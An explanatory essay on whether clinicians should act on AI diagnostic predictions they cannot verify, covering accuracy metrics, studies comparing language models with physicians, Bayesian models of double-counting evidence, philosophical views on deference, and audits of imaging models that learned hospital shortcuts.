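# When Clinicians Should Defer to AI Predictions They Cannot Verify

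## Predictions a clinician cannot check

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) models to read scans, interpret heart tracings and predict who will fall ill. Clinicians normally decide what to do with the output, but on some tasks the models now outperform the clinicians who check them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) starts with an example of disagreement in which a physician judges a patient's CT scan to be normal and an AI system detects an abnormality. If the physician is an experienced radiologist who looks at the scan again and still sees nothing, someone has to decide whether to send the patient home despite the AI system's finding.

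A clinician defers to a model by acting on its prediction in place of their own judgment, as the radiologist would by ordering a biopsy because of the flag. Seeing the flag and sending the patient home anyway would be an override. Pozzi and colleagues find supporters in the ethical literature for both policies, and for a third policy of calling in a second physician whenever the first disagrees with the model. A second physician is less helpful if no physician can see what the model responded to.

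Verifying a prediction means establishing, independently of the model and before acting, whether that particular prediction is right. Knowing that the model is usually right is not verification, and neither is reading an explanation the model produced.

AI safety researchers study the general version of this problem as scalable oversight, which covers methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge or correct a more capable AI system. Medicine is a useful case because clinicians already work with AI systems, and because what later happens to the patient often shows whether the clinician or the AI was right. How often it does depends on why the clinician could not verify the prediction.

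### Three reasons a clinician cannot verify

The most ordinary reason a clinician cannot check a prediction is lack of time. When a language model reads a thousand pages of hospital notes and proposes a diagnosis, a doctor can open the same notes, find the relevant blood result and see whether it fits. A radiologist can look again at the spot a model marked, pull up last year's scan or ask a colleague. But these checks take minutes that an emergency department or a busy screening service may not have. More staff or better tools would solve at least part of this problem.

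Some predictions rest on a signal that people cannot see. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, but cardiologists cannot reliably tell from it that a heart is pumping weakly. Models trained on many ECGs with matching heart ultrasounds can pick out a good share of these patients, and an ultrasound then shows whether the model was right. A clinician who orders that ultrasound is already deferring to the model, but at little risk to the patient. Operating because of the model's prediction alone would be much riskier.

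Cancer risk models also use a signal that clinicians cannot see, but their predictions take longer to check. A model takes a mammogram that radiologists have correctly read as normal and estimates the woman's chance of developing breast cancer over the next few years. An ultrasound can confirm or refute a single ECG prediction, but following one woman cannot show whether a risk score of 4% was right, because she will probably stay healthy whether her true risk is 1% or 8%. Researchers would have to follow a large group of women with the same score and see whether about 4% of them develop cancer.

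Some predictions are never confirmed or refuted. Suppose a model predicts that a patient is about to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctors give antibiotics and the patient stays well. Either the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked, and the doctors cannot tell which from the patient's chart.

Treatment advice has the same difficulty. Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical system, PE-TER, that advises on treating blood clots in the lung. Their example patient is 75, with a small clot in a minor artery, chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. PE-TER recommends full-dose blood thinners, the doctor prefers close monitoring without drugs, and clinical guidelines leave the choice open. If the patient takes the drugs and bleeds, nobody learns what would have happened without them. A randomised trial could show which policy works better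 on average for similar patients, but not whether PE-TER or the doctor was right about this one.

The CT scan in the opening example could belong to any of these groups. If the model marks a faint nodule, the radiologist can examine it more closely. If the model outputs only a score for the whole image, the radiologist doesn't know where to look, and the prediction has to be checked with a biopsy or a later scan. If surgeons remove a small tumour at once, nobody will find out whether it would ever have harmed the patient.

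### What the accuracy figures mean

A clinician who cannot verify an individual prediction must rely on the model's record. Researchers usually report that record as sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of the whole group who have the disease. The invented example below applies one model, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, in two places.

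| | Screening programme | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People with the disease (prevalence) | 100 (1%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| With the disease, flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| With the disease, missed | 10 | 200 |
| Without the disease, flagged | 990 | 800 |
| Without the disease, cleared | 8,910 | 7,200 |
| Chance that a flagged person has the disease | 90 of 1,080 (8%) | 1,800 of 2,600 (69%) |

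The model is the same in both columns. A radiologist who overrode every flag without looking at the scans would be right about eleven times in twelve in the screening programme, but wrong more than two times in three in the specialist clinic. So a clinician can infer rather little about a particular flag from a headline accuracy of 90%.

Many models output a probability instead of a flag. Such a model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 in 100 of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the disease. A model that is well calibrated in one setting can be poorly calibrated in another. If developers tuned the example model in the specialist clinic, it might give each person it flags a 69% probability of disease, but in a screening programme only 8% of those people would have it. Sensitivity and specificity can also change between hospitals, for instance when a model has learned a shortcut,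 such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray, that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of disease.

All these measures depend on a reference standard, which is whatever the study counts as the right answer, such as a biopsy, the opinion of an expert panel, or what later happened to the patient. A poor standard can make a good model look bad. Suppose the screening study relied on a panel of radiologists who missed 20 of the 100 cases, and the model flagged 18 of those 20. The study would then count 18 correct detections as false alarms. A model can match the panel under that standard but never beat it, so the study could not show whether the model detects more cases than radiologists do.

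### Models against physicians

Deference would be a less pressing question if clinicians were still clearly better at diagnosis. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared o1, an OpenAI language model that reasons at length before it answers, with two attending physicians (fully qualified senior hospital doctors). The cases were 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the physicians worked from the text of the medical record as it stood at three moments, and each time listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from the model. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

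| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, when staff sort new arrivals by urgency | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First evaluation by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two stages. The model's lead was widest at triage, when the record contains the least information and staff have the least time to check anything. The blinding seems to have worked, since one scorer answered "can't tell" 84% of the time when asked to guess the source of a list, and the other did so 94% of the time. The scoring was less consistent, and the two scorers gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

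Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes one emergency case in which a clinician could have checked the model's prediction, given time. A patient with a blood clot in the lung improved and then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model instead pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and it was right. That history was in the record, so a doctor who saw the suggestion could have looked it up and ordered tests to confirm it.

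The comparison group was small, with only two physicians, both specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine. All the patients came from one hospital. The physicians, like the model, worked from text, so they lacked whatever they would have learned from seeing the patients. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because decisions in an emergency department are often more about who needs treatment now and where each patient should go than about the exact diagnosis. In a separate experiment on teaching cases, an early version of the model, o1-preview, was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told the reporters that the model would probably have done worse on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

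However, the 67% describes o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI had already released o3 and GPT-5 by the time *Science* printed the paper in April 2026, so I would not treat the 67% as an estimate of what current models can do.

Doctors do not necessarily benefit from access to a strong model. In another experiment, Brodeur and colleagues reused scores from an earlier study of diagnostic cases. Median scores were 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for physicians who could consult it, and 74% for physicians with conventional resources. The study had only six cases, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

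Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has produced larger gaps in a simulation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a question-and-answer exercise. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must request everything else. A second language model releases findings from the full case file only on request. If the file lacks a test result, this model generates a fictional one that fits the case. A third model grades the final diagnosis against the published one. Physicians checked 112 of these grades and disagreed with five, most of which were too strict.

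MAI-DxO is one language model playing five doctors, who rank the likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check for consistency. The 2025 version ran on o3, and its most accurate setting solved 85.5% of the cases, while 21 generalist physicians averaged 20%. The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage because Nori and colleagues barred them from searching online, where they might have found the published cases. The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases, but this probably did not favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on those cases than on the full set.

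*Science* published a newer version of the study in October 2026, and this time some physicians could use references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83%, physicians with textbooks and online references scored 36%, and physicians without them scored 22%. The gap was smaller but still large on a second set of more typical emergency cases, where the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

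Most of this ability comes from the underlying model. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports that GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the journal cases alone and 83.2% with the orchestrator. The orchestrator made more difference to the estimated cost of tests and visits, which fell from $8,409 to $5,430 per case, compared with $4,725 for physicians with references. A version with a budget reached 80.9% for $2,241. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these results too are for a model more than a year old, although IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) lists both GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.5 as the best performers among the models that Microsoft tried.

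One of the simulated patients had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued a nerve disorder. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet almost without fruit, identified scurvy as a possibility, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. The diagnosis was hard to think of, but a clinician can easily check it with a test before starting treatment, so deference matters much less for predictions like this.

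The simulation leaves out much of what a clinician would need to know before relying on the system. Every patient in the journal cases has something seriously wrong, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people. The physicians were generalists working alone, who in practice would refer such patients to specialists. Simulated cases also cannot show whether a real patient would have fared better.

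Research with live patients is at an early stage. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan a study in which emergency patients interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that Microsoft had given no start date. The same month, as 字母榜 recounts, the hospital reported a feasibility study of Google's AMIE, a conversational system that took medical histories by text from 98 patients before their clinic visits. The treating clinicians could read the conversation or a summary in advance. A physician also supervised every conversation as it happened, which uses up much of the time such a system might save.

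## Theory: when following an opaque prediction is justified

A clinician who cannot verify a prediction can still work out whether acting on it is a good bet. The answer depends on how likely the patient is to have the disease and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Treating a healthy person is a false positive, and leaving a sick person untreated is a false negative. If p is the probability of disease, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive, and not treating has an expected cost of p × the cost of a false negative. Treatment is the better choice when

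p / (1 − p) > cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative.

The left side is the odds of disease. If missing the disease is 7/3 times as bad as treating a healthy person, the clinician should treat once the odds pass 3 to 7, a probability of 30%.

The threshold depends on the action as well as the disease. In the CT disagreement, the radiologist could order a biopsy, order another scan or send the patient home. If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, another scan is worthwhile whenever the probability of cancer is above about 2%. A biopsy can injure a healthy patient, so its threshold is higher. The same flag can therefore justify a scan but not a biopsy.

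A model's finding should change the clinician's estimate according to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is among people with the disease than among people without it. If a model flags 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. The clinician updates the estimate by multiplying the odds of disease by that ratio. Suppose the clinician puts the probability of disease at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, before the model flags the patient. The flag raises the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. If the treatment threshold is 30%, the clinician should treat.

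But this calculation assumes that the model's evidence is new to the clinician. Suppose the clinician's first estimate was 4%, and a blood result with a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 raised it to 10%. Suppose also that the model used the same blood result, which supplied half of its evidence. (Likelihood ratios multiply, so "half" is on a logarithmic scale, and 2.8 × 2.8 is about 8.) A clinician who multiplies the odds by 8 has counted the blood result twice. Only the other factor of 2.8 is new, and it raises the probability from 10% to 24%, which is too low to treat.

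| Share of the model's evidence already in the clinician's estimate | Likelihood ratio of what is new | Revised probability | Treat at a 30% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 47% | Yes |
| A quarter | 4.8 | 35% | Yes |
| Half | 2.8 | 24% | No |
| All | 1 | 10% | No |

The decision changes when the shared part reaches about 35%. Correlation neglect means treating the model's prediction as independent of one's own judgment when both rest on the same evidence. An experiment discussed later found it among radiologists. Clinicians can easily make this mistake with an opaque model because they can't see which evidence it used.

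The disagreement over the CT scan is a little different, because the radiologist saw nothing that would raise the estimate. How much the normal reading counts against the flag depends on whether the radiologist could have seen what the model responded to. An experienced radiologist's normal reading is evidence against the flag if the model responded to a nodule of the kind radiologists usually spot, but hardly any evidence if it responded to a pattern no human can see. The radiologist may be unable to tell which happened. Researchers can get around this by calculating the likelihood ratio only among patients whose scans radiologists had already read as normal. That figure accounts for any overlap between the radiologist's reading and the model's, and it can be very different from the figure for all patients.

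### How assistance can make a clinician worse

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this problem into a general theory of when a human, a human with AI assistance, or an AI system alone should make a decision. They define the value of a piece of information as the amount by which it would reduce the expected cost of mistakes if someone used it perfectly. The marginal value of the AI's information is the extra reduction it brings to someone who already has the human's information:

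marginal value = value of both together − value of the human's information alone.

The value an AI system adds to a clinician's own judgement can be much larger or smaller than the value of its information alone. In one of their examples, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a physician and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, probably too little to justify treatment. If the two are independent and both flag the patient, the probability is 83.1%. In other cases, the AI system adds little to what the clinician already knows. An AI summary of an X-ray might greatly help a novice but add almost nothing for an expert who has already read the X-ray. A model can therefore climb a diagnostic leaderboard without becoming a better assistant if it improves only at what the clinician can already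 do.

Amin and colleagues then prove that, for squared error and several other common measures of error, the actual benefit of assistance equals this marginal value minus a penalty for using the information badly. The penalty is zero for a clinician who combines all the information correctly, so seeing the AI's output could never leave that clinician worse off. Real clinicians are worse off whenever the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

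To calculate the penalty for correlation neglect, they imagine that the human and the AI system each draw on a set of small, equally informative cues about the patient. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI system's cues that the human already has. If the system uses 20 cues and the clinician knows 12 of them, λ is 0.6. The quality of each party's information is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows before examining the patient, τH for the human's information and τA for the AI system's, and let T be the sum of all three. The average squared errors are then:

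- human alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τH)
- AI system alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τA)
- human who sees the AI system's output and ignores the overlap: 1 / T + 2λτA / T²

The 1/T in the last line is the error the assisted human would have if the two sources were independent. The rest is the error caused by overlap, both because some of the information is not new and because the human counts it twice. It disappears when λ is zero.

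The overlap and the quality of the AI system determine which of the three has the smallest error. The table applies these formulas to the case Amin and colleagues plot, where τ₀ and τH both equal 1, so the AI system's precision can be read as a multiple of the clinician's.

| Overlap | Clinician alone is best | Assisted clinician is best | AI system alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Never | AI precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
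| Intermediate (0.67) | AI precision below 0.68 | From 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | AI precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is below one half, most of the AI system's information is new to the clinician, who gains from seeing it even if they double count the rest. With intermediate overlap, the clinician is better off without a weak system until it improves. With high overlap (above 0.75 in this case), assistance is never best, and either the clinician or the system should decide alone, whichever is more accurate.

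The harm from weak systems is fairly small in this example. When the AI system is half as precise as the clinician, the clinician's average squared error rises from 0.500 to 0.507 with an overlap of 0.67, and to 0.536 with an overlap of 0.85. So if the theory is roughly right about how clinicians combine evidence, correlation neglect alone probably cannot explain a large drop in performance.

By this account, a model that detects weak heart function from an ECG should be a good assistant, since cardiologists can't see the signal and the overlap is low. A model that looks for the same lung nodules as a radiologist is more likely to be in the bottom row.

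### Does automation eventually win?

In every row of the table, the AI system alone is best once it is good enough. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI systems keep improving and people's use of them does not. This is because a clinician who ignores overlap keeps giving their own information too much weight, so once the system has much better information, adding the clinician's view does more harm than good.

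The conclusion depends heavily on the clinician never learning. In the same theory, automation is never the best choice when the clinician combines the evidence correctly, because even a weak source adds something when weighted correctly. Training could help, and so could software that separates what is new from what the clinician already knows. Amin and colleagues also suggest training models to predict what clinicians miss, which would reduce the overlap directly. Alternatively, a formula could combine the clinician's estimate with the model's, but someone would have to fit it on cases that have both estimates. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that, without such data, a combined prediction is not guaranteed to beat both of its sources except under restrictive conditions.

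The AI system must also be able to become precise enough. In the theory, it improves by drawing on more cues from a fixed pool, such as test results and past records, and it can't improve once it has used them all. If using every cue in the pool made the system only 1.4 times as precise as the clinician, it would never reach the low-overlap row's threshold of 1.55, and the assisted clinician would always stay ahead. This could easily happen where much of the useful evidence comes from examining or talking to the patient and goes unrecorded. New sensors or better records would enlarge the pool, but they could also change the overlap, which the theory holds constant.

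Squared error is another simplification, because it doesn't measure whether an error changes the decision. With a treatment threshold of 30%, a clinician who believes 80% when they should believe 60% still makes the right decision, but one who believes 47% when they should believe 24% gives an unnecessary treatment. Both squared errors are large, and the second is only slightly larger. The harm from real double counting therefore depends on how many patients are near a threshold, which will vary by disease.

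Finally, the theory assumes that the clinician knows exactly how accurate the AI system is and is mistaken only about overlap. A clinician whose hospital has just installed a model usually doesn't know how accurate it is on that hospital's patients. A hospital therefore can't use the theory to conclude that it is time to automate unless it has measured both the overlap and the model's accuracy, though none of these limits shows that automation would do worse.

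### Whether reliability is enough

The calculations so far depend on how often the model is right, but not on how it works. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) calls the corresponding philosophical position the Validation View. On this view, clinicians are justified in using the output of a black-box AI system (one whose workings nobody can follow) if the system has passed the same kinds of tests as drugs and medical devices.

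The best argument for following opaque predictions is that doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and, as Funer (2022) notes in *The Deception of Certainty*, they still have only a rudimentary idea of how lithium works. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, and it took clinical trials to show that they were wrong. A clinician who insists on an explanation may therefore choose the less accurate of two methods, which harms patients.

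Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this into a position called computational reliabilism. A clinician is justified in believing a result if it came from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable:

- developers have checked it against known solutions and against experimental data;
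- its results are robust, and not an artefact of how someone built the model;
- it has a history of successes and failures in use;
- experts have examined it and endorsed it.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could replace this evidence. A program that explains a black box, for instance by colouring the important parts of an image, is usually opaque too, so the clinician would need a reason to trust its explanation. They accept that transparency can add to the case for a system's reliability, but do not think it is enough on its own.

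One difficulty for reliabilism is that a system's reliability depends on where it is used and on which cases. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatment, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A system can also be reliable across all of a hospital's scans but unreliable on the few where an experienced radiologist disagrees with it, which are the only scans where the radiologist has to choose whether to defer. I don't think this defeats reliabilism, but it means the radiologist needs to know how often the system has been right in similar disagreements.

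Durán and Jongsma also think that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. They give the example of an algorithm that reliably predicts which premature babies will develop sepsis. Doctors who believe the same prediction could still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once for safety. Others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never have become ill. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this reasoning compelling but still see reasons for fear, the first being that a justified belief in a result does not necessarily justify acting on it.

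So a reliabilist radiologist should accept that the flagged patient has a raised chance of disease if the AI's track record is good enough, even without seeing why. The radiologist can use the threshold rule to decide whether that chance is high enough for a biopsy, but only after someone has judged how bad an unnecessary biopsy and a missed disease would each be.

### Replacing one's own judgment

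A more radical view is that the clinician should stop weighing the evidence and adopt the model's answer. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that once AI systems surpass clinicians in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, clinicians will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with the systems', though they think this will be bad for patient-centred care. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines a strong version called AI preemptionism, in which the output of a recognised authority replaces the user's own reasons rather than adding to them.

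The argument for following an opaque prediction rests on track records. Suppose a model is right about 90% of scans and a radiologist about 80%. If each scan is either normal or abnormal, exactly one of the two readings is right whenever they disagree. The model is right in 69% of disagreements (18 of every 26) if their errors are independent, in 67% if they never err on the same scan, and in all of them if the radiologist also errs on every scan the model gets wrong. A radiologist who knows nothing about a disagreement except that it happened will therefore be right most often by siding with the model every time.

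However, the radiologist also knows which way they disagree. A model could be right in most disagreements overall because it is right nearly every time it clears a scan that the radiologist found suspicious, yet still be wrong most of the time when it flags a scan that the radiologist found normal. The radiologist may also have information about the patient that the model lacks.

Lange makes three objections, all of which philosophers had already raised against deferring completely to human experts. First, an authority may not have considered everything the user knows, and users are tempted to assume that an AI system has because such systems have been successful. Second, users can keep relying on a bad authority, and this is harder to notice with an AI system because it does not hesitate or show doubt as a human expert might. Third, a doctor who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained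 output has no reasons left to work from. A preemptionist could fairly reply to the last objection that the patient needs the right diagnosis more than the doctor needs to understand it. The other two are harder to dismiss because they concern errors that the doctor would fail to catch.

Lange instead proposes treating the AI system's output as strong evidence to weigh alongside everything else. Users would defer by default to a system proven superior, but withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds: the question is outside the system's validated area; there is evidence of bias or repeated errors; a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees; or the user has independent reasons that the system's output plausibly does not reflect. Lange thinks that few current systems meet the standard for default deference, although some narrow, well-validated imaging systems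 come close.

In the CT scan case, the radiologist's impression that the scan is normal is not a new reason, because the AI system had the same scan. Knowing that the patient had surgery in that part of the lung last year might be one, if the system never received the patient's history. The scan may also come from a type of scanner that nobody has tested the system on. The condition about comparable authorities is less clear. An experienced radiologist could claim to be a comparable authority, and then the default would never apply to the people who most often face the choice. It seems better to read the condition as requiring evidence that radiologists do about as well as the system on this kind of case.

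Amin and colleagues' theory creates a problem for Lange's alternative. Weighing all the evidence is best for someone who can do it correctly. But if a clinician double counts the evidence they share with the model, and that overlap is high, weighing is worse than letting the better source decide, as preemptionists recommend. Lange's rule partly avoids this problem, because a clinician who defers unless one of four conditions holds has fewer chances to double count than one who always averages the two opinions. But this only works if clinicians apply the conditions strictly, and a doctor can nearly always find some fact about a patient that the model might not have considered.

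### Asking another physician

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2022) proposes a simpler rule of calling in a second physician whenever the first disagrees with the AI system. If the first physician agrees with the system, they can go ahead. The reasoning, as Pozzi and colleagues explain it, is that two physicians can give each other reasons, learn from the exchange and share responsibility for the result, which an AI system can't do on equal terms with a physician. The rule also means that no one has to decide in advance whether the system or the physician is the better authority.

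A second opinion works well when the first physician has missed something. A second radiologist might notice the faint nodule, or recognise the flagged shape as a harmless scar. But a second radiologist is little help with a pattern that people can't see, and two radiologists with similar training who look at the same scan rely on largely the same information. Treating their agreement as two independent opinions against the model's prediction would again be correlation neglect.

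Pozzi and colleagues add practical objections to seeking a second opinion. A clot in the lung may need treatment before a second physician is available, and that physician might recommend a third option, adding to the disagreement.

Jongsma and Sand object to the other half of the rule, which requires no further justification when a physician and an AI system agree. Both can be wrong, so agreement should need justifying too. Pozzi and colleagues adopt the term "false confirmation" for cases in which a wrong AI output strengthens a physician's wrong belief. The mathematics supports this worry. If a clinician and an equally precise AI system err in opposite directions, ignoring the overlap makes no difference, because the best estimate is halfway between them either way. If both lean the same way, ignoring the overlap makes the clinician too confident. Double counting is therefore harmful mainly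 in the cases that Kempt and Nagel's rule would accept without further justification. Requiring a second opinion on every agreement would be far too expensive, but a hospital could have another physician review a random sample.

It also matters whether the physician or the AI system makes a diagnosis first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn that physicians may look at the AI system's diagnosis first and work backwards to one of their own that fits it. Disagreements would then disappear without anybody resolving them. Kempt and Nagel suggest a system that only reacts after the physician has committed to a diagnosis. This would also preserve an estimate that the AI system hasn't influenced, which is needed to measure overlap.

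### From a prediction to a decision

Holm argues that no AI output can settle what to do, however accurate it is. A treatment decision needs premises about what is good for the patient as well as what is likely to happen. Holm imagines a patient, Hannah, who might reject an effective treatment because it would stop her doing something she values highly, in which case the treatment would not be right for her, however statistically accurate the prediction.

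Under the threshold rule, the right decision can differ between patients even when the prediction and its accuracy are the same. Suppose the correct probability of disease is 24%. Treatment is a mistake for a patient who thinks a missed case is 7/3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because the threshold is then 30%. It is right for a patient who thinks a missed case is four times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 20%.

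This seems to me clearly correct, but it isn't a special reason to distrust AI, because it applies equally to a biopsy result or a consultant's opinion, neither of which includes the patient's values. Holm also argues, specifically about AI, that clinicians often need an explanation of the output. In shared decision-making, clinician and patient discuss the evidence and the options together. Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She will want to know why this is better than a smaller operation, and "the system is very accurate" is a poor answer. Funer similarly thinks that reliability is often enough, but that for some decisions, and perhaps most, physicians need reasons they can discuss with the patient.

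Durán and Jongsma reply that the patient needs an account of the treatments, their risks and their likely results, which a physician can give without being able to explain the algorithm. They recommend that systems present several suitable treatments and not just the one that seems most effective. I find this convincing for a system that estimates the chance of survival with each operation, because the woman can weigh those chances herself. It is less convincing for a system that only names an operation, because that recommendation already contains a judgment about how much a longer life is worth compared with the loss of a breast, and neither she nor her doctor can see what that judgment was.

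Explanations don't reliably solve this problem either. Holm acknowledges an "interpretability gap" in heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. A radiologist who sees a red patch over the lung still doesn't know what the model responded to there, and will tend to assume it was something a radiologist would have noticed. In the CT disagreement, this could make a worthless flag look reasonable. But a heat map still shows the radiologist where to look again, and if the patch covers a hospital's marker at the edge of the image, there is good reason to ignore the flag.

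The radiologist still has to tell the patient about the flag. If the model provides a calibrated probability, such as a 5% chance of cancer, they can discuss whether that risk justifies a biopsy. If it provides only the word "abnormal", the radiologist first has to estimate a probability from the model's track record.

### Keeping AI as a tool

Some philosophers of medicine prefer not to treat AI systems as authorities at all. In their view, doctors have authority because medicine uses a scientific method to find and test the causes of disease. AI systems rely on statistical correlations, which may be accurate without reflecting any cause. They therefore think doctors should use AI as a tool, like a stethoscope or a blood test, under medicine's own standards.

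This warning is sensible for treatment, because a model may correctly predict that patients with a certain blood value will die sooner even if changing that value does nothing for them. The argument is weaker for diagnosis, because a sign can be a good guide to a disease without causing it. Medical standards also do not require a known mechanism, and doctors have prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked. If a randomised trial found that patients did better when doctors followed a model's predictions, that would be causal evidence that following the model helps, even if nobody could explain the predictions.

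Calling something a tool also doesn't settle how much weight it should get. Doctors regularly act on a blood test that contradicts their own impression of a patient, and they are right to when the test is good enough. A doctor who always trusted their own impression over the test would harm people. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger of careless overrides with the 2015 crash of the Smiler roller coaster at Alton Towers in England. Staff overrode a computerised safety system, and the crash that followed seriously injured five people.

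Pozzi and colleagues reject any single protocol for disagreements because the clinician often has more than two options. For example, if PE-TER advises full-dose blood thinners, a doctor who would otherwise have given no drugs might choose a short course. But a compromise such as a middle dose could turn out worse than either alternative. The radiologist is in an easier position, because another scan would provide new evidence with little burden on the patient. If the threshold for ordering that scan is about 2%, it could be justified even when the model is usually wrong in its disagreements with radiologists.

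## Audits of imaging models that relied on shortcuts

A clinician who follows an opaque prediction because of the model's track record assumes that the record applies to the next patient. That assumption can be wrong if the record came from relying on a shortcut instead of signs of the disease. Researchers audit models for shortcuts, usually by testing them on altered images, on carefully chosen patients or at another hospital.

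### How a shortcut gets into a model

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for testing. The three sources supplied 158,323 images.

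A shortcut of this kind starts with a difference in disease rates between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also applied the pneumonia label more liberally.

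The source must also leave a trace in the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanner settings, image processing or file compression could leave such traces.

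Training then adjusts the network in whatever way reduces its errors, and in these data the hospital predicted the label very well. Mount Sinai supplied about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the two-hospital dataset, but only a fifth of the images without pneumonia. Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

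Developers normally test a finished model on data they set aside, but this doesn't reveal the shortcut, because the images come from the same hospitals and the shortcut still works. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on such a test, but only 0.815 in Indiana, 0.805 among Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 among the NIH's. The 0.931 overstated the network's performance at all three sites because much of it came from telling the two training hospitals apart, which doesn't help a doctor whose patients are all in one of them.

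To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. Each set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of the patients had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
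| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network that scored highest on the home hospitals' images scored lowest on the images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but they fell each time the gap between the hospitals widened.

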